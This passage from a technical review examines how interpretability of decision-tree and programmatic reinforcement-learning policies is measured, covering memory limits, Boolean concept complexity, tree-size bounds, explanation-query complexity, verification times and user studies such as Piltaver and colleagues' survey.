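That limit applies to chunks, which are familiar units of any size. A word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit, yet people can remember more than half as many words as digits. They can also learn to make bigger chunks. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised recoding groups of binary digits as single numbers until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row. Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was only a coincidence.

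Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the true limit of short-term memory is three to five chunks, about four on average. People seem to remember more when they can rehearse or group the items. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use.

Neither estimate applies directly to someone reading a decision tree. Cowan excludes experiments in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can look again and refresh their memory. A reader with the tree on the page can do the same. To trace one decision, they only have to keep track of which node they have reached, so following a path of 20 tests is tedious but possible.

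The memory limit matters more when the reader wants to consider all the reasons for an action together, perhaps to explain it or to compare it with another path. The reader then has to keep all the conditions on a path in mind, so path length matters more than the total number of nodes.

Path length only approximates the number of chunks. Four tests that put the gap between 20 and 50 metres and the speed between 5 and 10 metres per second define two ranges, which an experienced driver might remember as a single situation, such as following a car through town. But one oblique split with five weighted variables could take up several chunks.

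Programs can put a different load on memory, because someone tracing a loop may have to remember the current values of several variables while working out the next ones. Cowan also excludes tasks that combine storage with this kind of processing. He notes that one such task remains difficult even when *n* is 3: comparing each item in a series with the one *n* places earlier. A short program with three changing variables could therefore be harder to trace in one's head than a long program with none, and neither node count nor path length would show this.

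### Shorter formulas and easier concepts

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) provides the best-known experimental evidence that description length affects how hard a concept is to learn. A Boolean concept is a category defined by combining true-or-false features with "and", "or" and "not". If a policy chooses between two actions by testing true-or-false features, the states in which it takes one of those actions form a Boolean concept.

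Feldman measured a concept's complexity by the number of literals in the shortest formula for it, where a literal is one appearance of a feature or its negation. For example, "(a and b) or (a and not b)" has four literals, but it means the same as "a", so the concept's complexity is 1. The concept "(a and b) or (not a and not b)" has no shorter formula, so its complexity is 4.

The participants learned to recognize invented species of amoeba. Each amoeba had three or four binary features, such as the shape and size of its nuclei. For each concept, a screen showed all the members of the species in its upper half and the rest of the amoebas in its lower half for 10 to 20 seconds. The participants then saw all 8 or 16 amoebas one at a time and said which belonged to the species. The experiment covered 41 types of concept with 215 participants. Most types appeared in two versions, one with the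 smaller group labelled as the species and one with the larger.

People made more mistakes on concepts with longer minimal formulas and fewer when the species was the smaller group. These two factors together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013) attributes almost 20% of the variation to the labelling, which leaves roughly 30% for formula length. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) considered the result important but asked how far it would generalize beyond Boolean concepts. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) later found that description length also gave a good account of how well people learned a wide range of two-dimensional concepts.

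These results offer only indirect support for counting nodes. The participants learned categories from examples and never had to read a formula. Feldman's measure is a property of the concept, whereas a node count depends on how the concept is written. A learning algorithm might produce a tree of 50 nodes for the concept "a", but the concept's Boolean complexity would still be 1.

### Corrections and rival accounts

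Feldman's formulas were not always the shortest. This matters most for six concept types that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied in 1961, each with three features and four positive examples. Type I is the easiest for people to learn, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V are about equally difficult, and type VI is the hardest. Feldman's values reproduced this order exactly, but for type III he had missed a shorter formula:

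```
Original:  (not a and not (b and c)) or (a and not b and c)    6 literals
Shorter:   (not a and not c) or (not b and c)                  4 literals
```

Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, applied a better minimization procedure and found that the new values no longer predicted the order. The table compares the original values with the corrected ones that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird give. It also shows the number of "mental models" in their theory and the size of the smallest decision tree that tests one feature at a time.

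| Type | Literals, original | Literals, corrected | Mental models | Nodes in smallest tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 4 | 15 |

The corrected literal counts are the same for types II and III, although people find type III harder. The counts also separate types III, IV and V, which people find about equally hard. Tree size never ranks an easier type as more complex than a harder one, but it separates types III and IV by four nodes, though people's performance on them differs little or not at all.

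In this theory, a mental model is an imagined case in which the concept applies. People simplify the cases by dropping irrelevant features. If a disease always involves a fever and a rash, with or without a headache, they need only one model, "fever and rash". For these six types, the number of models equals the number of "yes" leaves in the smallest tree. This gives some psychological support to counting leaves, but the two numbers may differ for larger concepts because models, unlike leaves, can overlap.

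Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, who favour the mental-model theory, compared three theories of concept difficulty on Feldman's full set of concepts. The number of mental models explained 57% of the variation in difficulty. A later theory of Feldman's, which breaks concepts down into simpler components, explained about 50%. Vigo's theory, from *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (2009), explained about 42%. It bases difficulty on the size of a category and how far the category stays the same when a feature changes.

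They also object that there is no good reason to allow only "and", "or" and "not". Adding "or else" (one or the other, but not both) makes the predictions worse. Type VI, the hardest for people, then needs only 3 literals, fewer than type III.

People's own descriptions seldom match the shortest formula either. In another experiment, participants had to work out how three switches controlled a light, and only 2% of their descriptions were minimal Boolean ones. *Complexity minimization in rule-based category learning* (2007) also reports evidence that people use non-minimal rules. In the switch experiment, every theory predicted that one concept would be difficult, but it was easy because the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off". The obvious formula for that concept has 6 literals, and its smallest tree has 11 nodes. The word "all" makes the concept simple, but Boolean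 formulas have no such word.

*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) cites Feldman for the claim that people can understand logical rules with a Boolean complexity of up to 5 to 9, depending on their ability. Feldman's article gives no such limit and reports that accuracy declines gradually as complexity increases. The range is seven plus or minus two, so it probably comes from Miller, whose experiments concerned memory for lists.

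Nemecek and colleagues use the limit of 5 to 9 items to argue for shallow trees, and they set a maximum depth of four. They also mention a more practical reason, that such a tree fits on a sheet of A4. At that depth, the rule for any one leaf has at most four conditions, which is below the range. But a full tree has 15 tests, and a single formula for when it outputs "yes" can take 22 literals. Each rule is therefore within the limit, but the whole tree exceeds it.

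### A constant that can outweigh the policy

Feldman compares his measure to Kolmogorov complexity, which extends the idea of a shortest description from Boolean formulas to programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. If A and B are universal languages, meaning that each can express any computation, there is a constant c such that

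```
|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c      for every object x
```

where K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in the two languages. The constant depends on A and B but not on x.

The proof uses an interpreter, written in A, that runs programs written in B. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with A and B swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

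An interpreter of 500 symbols makes almost no difference to an object whose shortest program has a billion symbols, but it is much longer than policies of 5 and 50 symbols, so the invariance theorem barely constrains their lengths in another language. It allows the policy that needs 5 symbols in one language to need 505 in the other, and the one that needs 50 to need fewer than 10. The actual differences are often much smaller, especially between similar languages, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the ranking will stay the same.

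In the Karel robot language, this program walks the robot to the nearest wall in front of it:

```
while frontIsClear: move
```

The policy has 3 nodes. If the language's designer adds a built-in action called `moveToWall`, the same policy has 1 node, although the robot's movements and task are unchanged.

Adding a built-in action can also reverse a ranking. In the original language, the plain walk has 3 nodes and the marker-laying policy, which puts down a marker before each step, has 4. If the designer instead adds an action that lays markers all the way to the wall, the marker-laying policy has 1 node and the walk still has 3. A designer can reduce any single policy to one node by adding the right action.

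Counting the definition as part of the policy makes this harder to exploit. Suppose the body of `moveToWall` adds 3 nodes, its name adds 1, and each use adds 1 more. A policy that walks to a wall once then grows from 3 nodes to 5. With two uses the totals are equal at 6, and from three uses onwards the definition saves space, so an abstraction reduces the total only when the policy reuses it enough. But this rule counts a name the reader already knows the same as one they have to learn. Experiments with newly defined concepts can test the effect of that difference.

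### One behaviour, many sizes

The invariance theorem doesn't apply to decision trees, because they are not a universal language. A tree has no loops or arithmetic, so it cannot contain a fixed interpreter that runs programs. The difference in size between a tree and an equivalent program therefore has no constant bound, and for some behaviours it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Parity is the standard example. Suppose a controller reads ten on-off switches and opens a valve if an odd number of them are on. Changing any one switch changes the correct action. If a path in a decision tree skipped a switch, two states that differed only in that switch would reach the same leaf, and the tree would be wrong in one of them. Every path must therefore test all ten switches, so each leaf covers just one of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible states and the tree needs 1,024 leaves.

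In a language with sums and remainders, the policy takes one line:

```
if sum(switches) % 2 == 1: openValve else: closeValve
```

Other ways of writing the policy fall in between. A decision diagram can merge branches, so after each switch it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

| Representation | Size |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2,047 nodes |
| Formula with "and", "or" and "not" | 112 literals (a construction, not a proven minimum) |
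| Decision diagram | 21 nodes |
| Program with sums and remainders | 1 line |

If the programming language has "if" and "else" and can express the same tests as a tree, any tree can be rewritten as a program of nested conditions whose size is at most a small multiple of the tree's. A tree can therefore be much larger than the shortest equivalent program, but not much smaller.

All these versions describe the same behaviour, so none of the sizes in the table can be the complexity of the behaviour itself. A reader who follows one path of the tree will find the right action after ten tests, but may not notice that the rule is about odd and even numbers. The one-line program makes the rule obvious to a reader who knows what a remainder is. Learning parity from examples is a different task, and the three-feature version is type VI, the hardest of the Shepard concepts to learn.

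A decision tree of any size may not work for a policy that needs memory. Carvalho and colleagues describe trees as stateless programs, in contrast to programs with while-loops, which can have internal state. Suppose a Karel robot in a narrow, closed corridor has to walk to one end, turn around, walk to the other end and stop. At both ends it perceives walls in front and on both sides, but it must turn at the first and stop at the second. A tree that tests only the robot's current perceptions has to choose the same action in both places. A program can do the task with 8 nodes: a walking loop, two left turns and the same loop again. If the language includes `moveToWall`, the program needs only 4 nodes.

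### Hardness of finding the smallest tree

Even within one representation, a reported size often shows only that a policy of that size exists. Nemecek and colleagues note that constructing an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, a result that goes back to Hyafil and Rivest in 1976. In practice, this means that nobody knows an algorithm that always finds the best tree in a reasonable time as problems grow. Hyafil and Rivest proved their result for trees that minimize the average number of tests. (How hard it is to answer questions about a tree one already has is a separate matter.)

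Most researchers therefore use greedy algorithms such as CART, which pick the split that looks best at each node without planning ahead. Suppose that a policy brakes exactly when two particular on-off sensors out of ten disagree. The smallest tree for this policy has 7 nodes. But if the algorithm learns from a table of all 1,024 states, none of the ten possible first splits looks useful, because the vehicle brakes in half of the states on each side of every split. If the algorithm picks one of the eight irrelevant sensors, the same problem recurs on both sides, and the finished tree will have at least 15 nodes even though it represents the same policy.

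Finding the shortest formula for a concept is also intractable in general, so Feldman used approximate methods, which gave values that were too high. These errors changed whether the theory fitted a well-known result, even for formulas with only three features.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and exact methods work on some practical problems. Nemecek and colleagues mention one by Hua and colleagues that handled a dataset of over 245,000 examples in less than 2,000 core-hours. But unless a paper uses such a method and proves that its tree is minimal, the reported size is only an upper bound on the minimum. If one algorithm produces a 20-node tree and another a 200-node tree, the second policy isn't necessarily more complicated, because the second algorithm may just have represented it less compactly.

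### Size bounds for gridworld policies

Few researchers have proved how large a good programmatic policy needs to be. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) do this in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* for gridworlds where a square is divided into convex regions, each with its own set of permitted directions. The agent must reach a target region from a starting point in as few moves as possible.

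Choosing one action per region is not always enough. In one of their examples, the shortest path crosses a triangular region twice, going right the first time and left the second. Their language instead describes a policy as a series of subgoals. Each part of the program is a loop that runs until the agent reaches a given edge. Inside the loop, instructions specify which segment to head for from each edge and which end of that segment to prefer. They also give alternatives in case the agent can't reach the first choice.

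In another example, the agent spirals around a target in the middle of the square. One loop with four instructions is enough, because the agent can reuse them on every circuit. A list of individual moves would get longer with each circuit.

Shabadi and colleagues prove that if the world has n regions and the agent can reach the target, some optimal program has a size of at most O(n^4), meaning that its size grows no faster than a constant times n^4. The main steps are:

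1. An algorithm works backwards from the target to find a shortest path.
2. It goes along the path and starts a new loop in the program whenever the path reaches an edge for the first time. If the path circles through the same edges again, the algorithm merges the repeated instructions.
3. There are at most n^2 edges, so there are at most n^2 loops. The m-th loop involves at most m edges and needs at most 12 targets for each, or 12m in all.
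4. Adding 12m for every m from 1 to n^2 gives a total of about 6n^4.

The sum in the last step is 3,900 targets for the five regions of the spiral, while the printed program has 5. The bound is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on the number of moves.

An instruction count also leaves out the length of the numbers in the program. The proof assumes that the program can store the coordinates of any segment in constant space, which Shabadi and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. When they drop the assumption, their bound on the space for a single segment grows with the number of segments on the path. A program could therefore have few instructions and still contain fractions too long to read comfortably.

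The theorem gives no lower bound on program size, so it doesn't show that any gridworld needs a large program. It also covers only policies that take the fewest possible moves. Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether a much smaller program could come close to that minimum. That question is more useful to someone who would accept a few extra moves to get a policy they can read.

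## Running time and checking time as substitutes for a reader

Trees, programs and neural networks are made of different parts, so counting parts is a poor way to compare them. Some researchers instead measure how long a computer takes to run a policy, prove something about it or explain one of its decisions. They use that time as a proxy for the effort a person would need.

### Questions about a single decision

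Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to explain one of their outputs. Their models take on-off inputs and answer yes or no. Suppose a vehicle has three such inputs and brakes by this rule:

```
if near:
    if fast:         brake
    else:
        if wet:      brake
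        else:        keep going
else:                keep going
```

An obstacle is near, the vehicle is fast and the road is dry, so it brakes. The paper defines three main queries about such a decision:

- *Minimum change required* asks how few inputs would have to change to flip the output. The answer here is one, because a slow vehicle would have kept going.
- *Minimum sufficient reason* asks for the smallest set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output, whatever the others are. "Near" and "fast" are enough together, but neither is enough alone.
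- *Count completions* fixes some inputs and counts how many settings of the rest give a "yes". With only "near" fixed, the vehicle brakes in three of the four possible cases.

A fourth query, *check sufficient reason*, only asks whether a proposed set of inputs is sufficient.

The paper applies these queries to free binary decision diagrams, perceptrons, and neural networks with one or more hidden layers. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that its branches may merge. No path may test the same input twice. A perceptron, or linear threshold unit, outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The braking rule can also be written this way, as 2 × near + fast + wet ≥ 3, where each input is 1 if true and 0 if false.

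| Query | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear threshold units | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

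"Polynomial time" means computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known algorithm is always that fast. Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems are harder still.

An algorithm can find the minimum change in a tree by working up from the leaves. A leaf with the opposite output gets the value 0, and a leaf with the same output gets infinity. Each test then gets the value of the branch the state already takes or 1 plus the value of the other branch, whichever is smaller. In the braking example, the "wet" test gets 0, the "fast" test gets 1 and the root also gets 1, so the minimum change is 1. The algorithm visits each node once, so for this query the node count does predict the computing time.

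Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard even for ordinary decision trees. The tests on the path always form a sufficient reason, but not always the smallest one. Since checking a proposed reason is quick, a computer can try removing the tests one at a time, keeping only those needed for the reason to stay sufficient. None of the remaining tests is superfluous, but a different, shorter set may still exist.

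This query is easy for a linear threshold unit. The computer ranks the inputs by how strongly their current values push towards the output, then selects them in that order until the remaining inputs can't reverse the output. Counting completions is the hard query for this class. It becomes manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, and an efficient approximation exists for any weights. Trees and linear units each do better on one query, and Barceló and colleagues draw no overall conclusion about which is more interpretable. Neural networks do worse than trees on all four queries.

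Later papers sometimes simplify this result. The 2024 INTERPRETER paper by Kohler and colleagues cites it as showing that explanation queries can be answered in polynomial time for decision trees but not for multi-layer networks. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, that is true of three of the four queries, but not of finding the smallest sufficient reason.

The results are also little help in choosing between two trees. They describe how the worst case grows over a whole class, so a tree with 7 nodes and a tree with 7 million get the same entry in the table. The paper's only result about size within a class concerns the depth of neural networks. Under a further assumption about complexity, it shows that networks of a restricted kind with 6 layers are more interpretable than those with 36, judged by the minimum-change query, but it doesn't distinguish 6 layers from 7.

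Another problem is that computing time is measured relative to the size of the model, which may be huge. The parity controller's tree roughly doubles in size with each extra switch, so a query that takes polynomial time in the size of the tree takes exponential time in the number of switches.

Most control policies also test numbers rather than on-off inputs. Treating "gap > 20" and "gap > 50" as separate on-off inputs would make the queries include impossible states, in which the gap is over 50 but not over 20. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. They suggest that later work should study what makes a model hard to interpret in practice and include questions about the whole model. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies the complexity approach to ensembles, which combine several models, and *Additive Models Explained*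 (2025) applies it to models that add up separate contributions from their inputs.

### Time to verify a policy

Verification is a more practical version of the same idea. The VIPER paper, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, measures how long it takes to compute a policy's robustness in a given state. Robustness is the largest ε for which the action stays the same when every state variable moves by up to ε, so it resembles the minimum-change query for numerical inputs. For a tree, the software finds the distance to the closest state in each leaf with a different action and keeps the smallest.

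Bastani and colleagues did this for policies that play Atari Pong, at five randomly chosen states.

| Policy | Software | Time per state |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree, 769 nodes | Linear programming | Just under 2.9 seconds |
| DAgger tree, 7,967 nodes | Linear programming | 36 to 40 seconds |
| Neural network | Reluplex | 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds; one unfinished after an hour |

The two trees can be compared fairly directly because both scored a perfect 21 and were checked with the same method. The larger tree had about ten times as many nodes and took 12 to 14 times as long to check.

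The comparison with the network is much less controlled, because Bastani and colleagues used different software to verify it. The times therefore reflect the quality of two tools as well as the difference between a tree and a network. The search with Reluplex also stopped within 0.1 of the answer, while the tree method stopped within 0.00001, and the network wasn't the one the tree had imitated. A faster verifier would narrow the gap without making any network easier to read. Kohler and colleagues ran the verification experiment in their 2025 paper only on neural networks, so it can't settle the comparison with trees.

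The INTERPRETER paper says that VIPER's trees have too many decision rules to be interpretable, although the 769-node tree takes only seconds to check. Verification can find mistakes that testing misses, even in a small tree. In a toy version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver then found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues studied that case by hand, found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, and added a test at the top of the tree to correct it. The solver then proved that the repaired tree, which was slightly larger, never loses.

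Some properties, such as stability, depend on more than the policy. In cart-pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, a tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect score, which only requires the pole to stay up. Neither VIPER's first tree for the stability test nor its neural teacher was stable in the engineer's sense of settling at the goal. Bastani and colleagues trained another three-node tree from a different teacher, with a linear formula at each leaf, and proved it stable in a small region around the goal. The proof took 3.9 seconds and needed a model of the cart's physics.

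### Policies as plain Python

Running time is easier to measure than verification time because it requires no property to prove. But it depends heavily on the software that runs the policy. The INTERPRETER paper timed trees with 64 oblique tests and compared them with their neural teachers:

| Policy and software | Average time per decision |
|---|---|
| Tree as a Python program | 79 microseconds |
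| Tree as a scikit-learn object | 236 microseconds |
| Neural network in PyTorch | 466 microseconds |

Converting the tree from an object in scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, to plain Python made it run three times as fast without changing the tests a person would have to follow. The running times of the scikit-learn tree and the network differ by only a factor of two. Running time can be a proxy for reading effort only if all the policies run in the same way.

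The 2025 paper by Kohler and colleagues tries to arrange this. Its procedure is:

1. Take neural networks that already perform a task well and distil them into 15 classes of policy. These are linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees of 4 to 128 nodes, and small neural networks. This gives about 40,000 policies.
2. "Unfold" each policy into a plain Python program that writes out every operation in sequence.
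3. Measure the program's running time per decision, as a proxy for tracing one decision, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for reading the whole policy.
4. Compare both measurements with the policy's return.

Unfolding makes the biggest difference for neural networks. In a numerical library, one layer of a network takes one line of code whatever its size:

```
h = relu(W @ x + b)
```

Here W is a table of weights, x is the state, b is a list of constants and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Unfolded, a layer with two inputs and two units might look like this:

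```
h0 = max(0,  0.8*gap - 1.5*speed + 2.0)
h1 = max(0, -0.3*gap + 0.9*speed - 1.0)
```

A layer of 16 units would take 16 such lines. Kohler and colleagues found that, without unfolding, their measures gave similar results for policies of different sizes. This is unsurprising for small networks, because a library call has a fixed overhead that can mask the time taken by the few multiplications inside it.

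With unfolding, trees were faster than networks but not always smaller in bytes. For example, a balanced tree of 127 nodes contains 63 tests, but each decision uses only 6 of them. A network with 8 inputs, 2 hidden units and 4 possible actions has only 24 weights and 6 constants, but it uses all of them for every decision. The tree therefore runs faster, even though the network is shorter to print. A person would probably also find the tree easier to follow, but running time alone doesn't show this, because a computer multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, while most people find comparing them easier.

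No class of policy was best on every task. A neural network had the best trade-off between performance and the interpretability measures on LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, and a tree had the best on Pong. One possible reason is that landing requires balancing position, speed and angle against one another, which a weighted sum can express more compactly than a tree of thresholds. The result is a fair objection to assuming that trees are always more interpretable, but only if the two measures track what people find hard to understand.

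### How far people agree with the proxies

Kohler and colleagues collected no new data from people, but support their measures by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. Agreement about whole classes of policy is a fairly weak test, because choosing at random between trees and networks would match the user studies half the time. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of size within a class, such as whether people understand a 16-node tree better than a 64-node one. Program size didn't always favour trees, so the two proxies sometimes rank trees and networks differently, and then at most one of them can match a study in which trees did better.

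A stronger test would ask people to work through policies that take a known amount of computation. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had already done something close to this for classifiers in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They counted the operations in a plain Python version of each model instead of timing it, so the hardware did not affect the measure. About 1,000 online participants worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) or a small neural network. They then had to give the output after a small change to one input. For the logistic regression and the neural network, the first task was a worksheet with a blank for each multiplication and sum.

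As the number of operations increased, participants took longer and their accuracy on the two tasks combined fell. With the largest networks, they could no longer do the tasks reliably. This is evidence that the number of operations can serve as a proxy for interpretability, at least for single decisions.

The results from Slack and colleagues are weaker evidence that operation counts improve on path length. For a tree, they count a memory access and a leaf check at every node on the path, plus a comparison at every test. Their example gives 17 operations for a path of 5 tests and 32 for a path of 10, which is 3 per test plus 2. Within trees, the operation count therefore ranks decisions exactly as path length does. It adds information only when comparing different kinds of models, where the number of operations rises with the amount of arithmetic. People may have made more mistakes on networks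 because there were more steps, or because the steps involved multiplying decimals. Slack and colleagues do keep separate totals for arithmetic and true-or-false operations, but they count memory lookups as arithmetic.

### Loops, sparsity and episode length

Kohler and colleagues list three limits of their approach: loops, sparsity and episode length. Loops matter most for programmatic policies. The marker-laying program runs about twenty times as long in a hundred-cell corridor as in a six-cell one, but it is no harder to understand, so total running time greatly overstates the effort of understanding it. Unfolding the loop would be worse still, since it would turn a three-line program into a long list of identical steps. It also can't be done in advance if the program has to work in corridors of any length.

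Sparsity means a policy uses only a few of the available inputs, or many of its weights are zero. In one network that Slack and colleagues showed to participants, a hidden unit multiplied all three of its inputs by 0.0. A person can see immediately that the sum is zero, but an operation count still includes the three multiplications. An unfolded program also includes them unless someone removes them first.

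When researchers add up running time over a whole task, the total depends on episode length. In CartPole, an episode ends when the pole falls, or after 500 steps at most. A policy that drops the pole after 20 steps has one twenty-fifth of the total running time of an equally fast policy that never drops it, so the failing policy is much more interpretable by this measure. Time per decision avoids this problem but ignores how many decisions an operator has to follow.

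Byte counts also depend on variable names. Renaming the variable `x3` to `horizontal_speed` adds 14 bytes every time it appears, but makes the program easier to read. This doesn't bias comparisons between policies that use the same names, but it rules out comparing byte counts across papers that name their variables differently.

### Return to counting leaves

Recent work hasn't settled on running time and checking time as measures of interpretability. In a 2026 paper on the difficulty of learning trees by reinforcement learning, Kohler, Akrour and Preux justify trees because people can read a prediction from the root to a leaf. *Scheduling That Speaks* takes its depth limit of 4 from an earlier paper on programmatic policies. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* builds directly on the 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues but goes back to counting leaves,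 because a leaf count does not depend on how a program is written.

A leaf count is independent of variable names and code style, but it still depends on whether redundant leaves have been merged. Merging two neighbouring leaves that have the same action lowers the count without changing what the policy does. The pruning paper merges such leaves after every step.

The paper's main pruning method, DACP, also shows how far running time and size can diverge. It runs the policy, counts how often each node is visited and removes a batch of the least visited nodes. If the return falls below a set minimum, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, to keep the few rarely visited nodes that matter. On LunarLander with continuous actions, DACP reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average return fell from 236.5 to 206.4. An intermediate tree with 126 leaves scored only 163.5,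 although returns varied widely between episodes.

Rarely visited nodes have little effect on average running time. Suppose a branch with 32 leaves and 5 further levels of tests handles 1% of the states. Replacing it with a single leaf removes 31 leaves and a good deal of text, but shortens the average path by only 0.05 tests. The improvement is therefore clear when measured in bytes or leaves but almost undetectable in average running time.

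The pruning paper claims that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. It cites a position paper by Freitas and a conceptual analysis by Lipton that reports no experiment. Its conclusions about its own results are more cautious, and it says that user studies are still needed to find out which measures track human understanding.

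## Experiments in which people work through trees and rules

Several research groups have given people a tree or a set of rules, asked them questions about it, and recorded how accurately and quickly they answered. Most of these trees and rules classify animals, patients or loan applicants rather than control anything, but following a classification tree to a leaf is the same task as tracing one decision of a decision-tree policy.

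### Leaf depth and leaf count

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people up to 98 questions about small trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, fish and insects. The respondents were data-mining researchers, computer scientists and students in Slovenia and Croatia. Fifty-two of them finished the survey, and the other 17 did only the first task. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and their tests had two, three or four possible outcomes. Four of the tasks had right answers:

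| Task | What respondents had to do | Mean time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of an animal described by ten attributes | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which attributes would have to change, and which stay the same, to get a different class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that don't fly | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

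The classify task tests how well people trace one decision, and the explain task is a form of counterfactual simulation. The validate and discover tasks require people to use more of the tree, so they are closer to what an engineer does when auditing a policy.

For each question, Piltaver and colleagues recorded what they call the question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer it. In the classify task, this is the length of the path to the leaf for the animal being classified. A large tree can have a question of depth 1 if one of its leaves is directly below the root. They then compared questions that differed by one step in question depth, leaf count or number of outcomes per test and matched on the other two.

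Question depth had the clearest effect. In the classify task, a deeper leaf significantly increased answering time in 13 of 18 comparisons and reported difficulty in 16 of 18, though these counts don't measure how many seconds each extra test added. Accuracy didn't change in this task, probably because almost everyone answered correctly. In the other three tasks, accuracy tended to fall with depth, but not significantly.

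Some of the extra time in the explain task was spent clicking, because the number of clicks needed equalled the question depth. The other tasks needed only one click. Statement length can't explain the effect in the validate task either. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues describe an earlier version of the survey in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, where they explain that statements had two conditions at every leaf depth except 1.

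Leaf count mattered less, because extra leaves slowed people down only on harder questions, where the leaf was deep or the tests had more than two outcomes. The difference between the two effects was smaller in the validate and discover tasks. The size of a tree therefore matters more to someone looking for surprises in it than to someone tracing a single decision, who can ignore most of a large tree.

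Piltaver and colleagues conclude that leaf count is a usable measure only for sufficiently deep leaves and for trees whose tests have more than two outcomes. This limits its use for decision-tree policies, whose tests usually have two outcomes.

Combining attributes created tests with more outcomes. For example, "aquatic" and "breathes" became one test with three answers: aquatic and doesn't breathe, aquatic and breathes, and terrestrial. This makes the tree shallower but gives the reader more to take in at each node. On harder questions, people took longer when tests had more outcomes.

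The survey measured the effects of overall depth and layout only by asking for opinions. Respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant the two were equally comprehensible. For two trees with nine leaves each, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4, the average rating was just 0.15. On layout, 42% preferred a tree with its shallower branches on the left, and fewer than 10% preferred a random arrangement.

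People took longer and made more mistakes when they checked a negated statement instead of a positive one, and this difference was larger than the effects of question depth, leaf count and outcomes per test. Every "no" branch in a tree adds a negation to the path. In the chain-shaped driving policy, for example, the path to "brake hard" means that the gap is not over 50 metres, the gap is not over 20 metres, and the speed is not below 5. But the survey varied the wording of the question and not the tree, so it doesn't show that "no" branches are as hard as negated statements.

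Experience also affected accuracy. In the discover task, data-mining experts answered 89% of questions correctly and students 64%, although both groups read the same trees.

### Two measures that weight the leaves

Piltaver and colleagues propose two measures based on these results. Each gives every leaf *l* a weight:

```
c1 = sum over all leaves of  w_l × d_l
c2 = sum over all leaves of  w_l × (sum of b_i along the path to l)
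```

Here w_l is the weight of the leaf, d_l is its depth, and b_i is the number of outcomes of test i.

For the driving policy, if every leaf has a weight of 1, c1 is 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 for the chain and 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 for the balanced tree. If each weight is the share of states that reach the leaf, c1 is the average path length. The weights can also make explicit which states matter to the reader. An engineer who only cares about braking could give the two braking leaves a weight of 1 and the others 0, making c1 6 for the chain and 4 for the balanced tree.

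Both measures reflect a tree's meaning only through the weights, for example if the user gives more weight to an important class, though Piltaver and colleagues describe them as accounting for semantics as well as structure. Renaming "gap" to "F7" would leave both measures unchanged, yet the study's respondents rated a tree with meaningful names 1.54 points higher on average than the same tree with meaningless ones, on a scale from −3 to 3.

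The survey also asked respondents to rate how comprehensible each of 11 trees was as a whole. Leaf count matched those ratings better than either new measure:

| Measure | Correlation with average rating |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| c2, weighted by the share of animals in each leaf | 0.94 |
| c2, all weights equal to 1 | 0.90 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| c1, all weights equal to 1 | 0.74 |
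| Tree depth | 0.57 |
| Outcomes per test | 0.17 |

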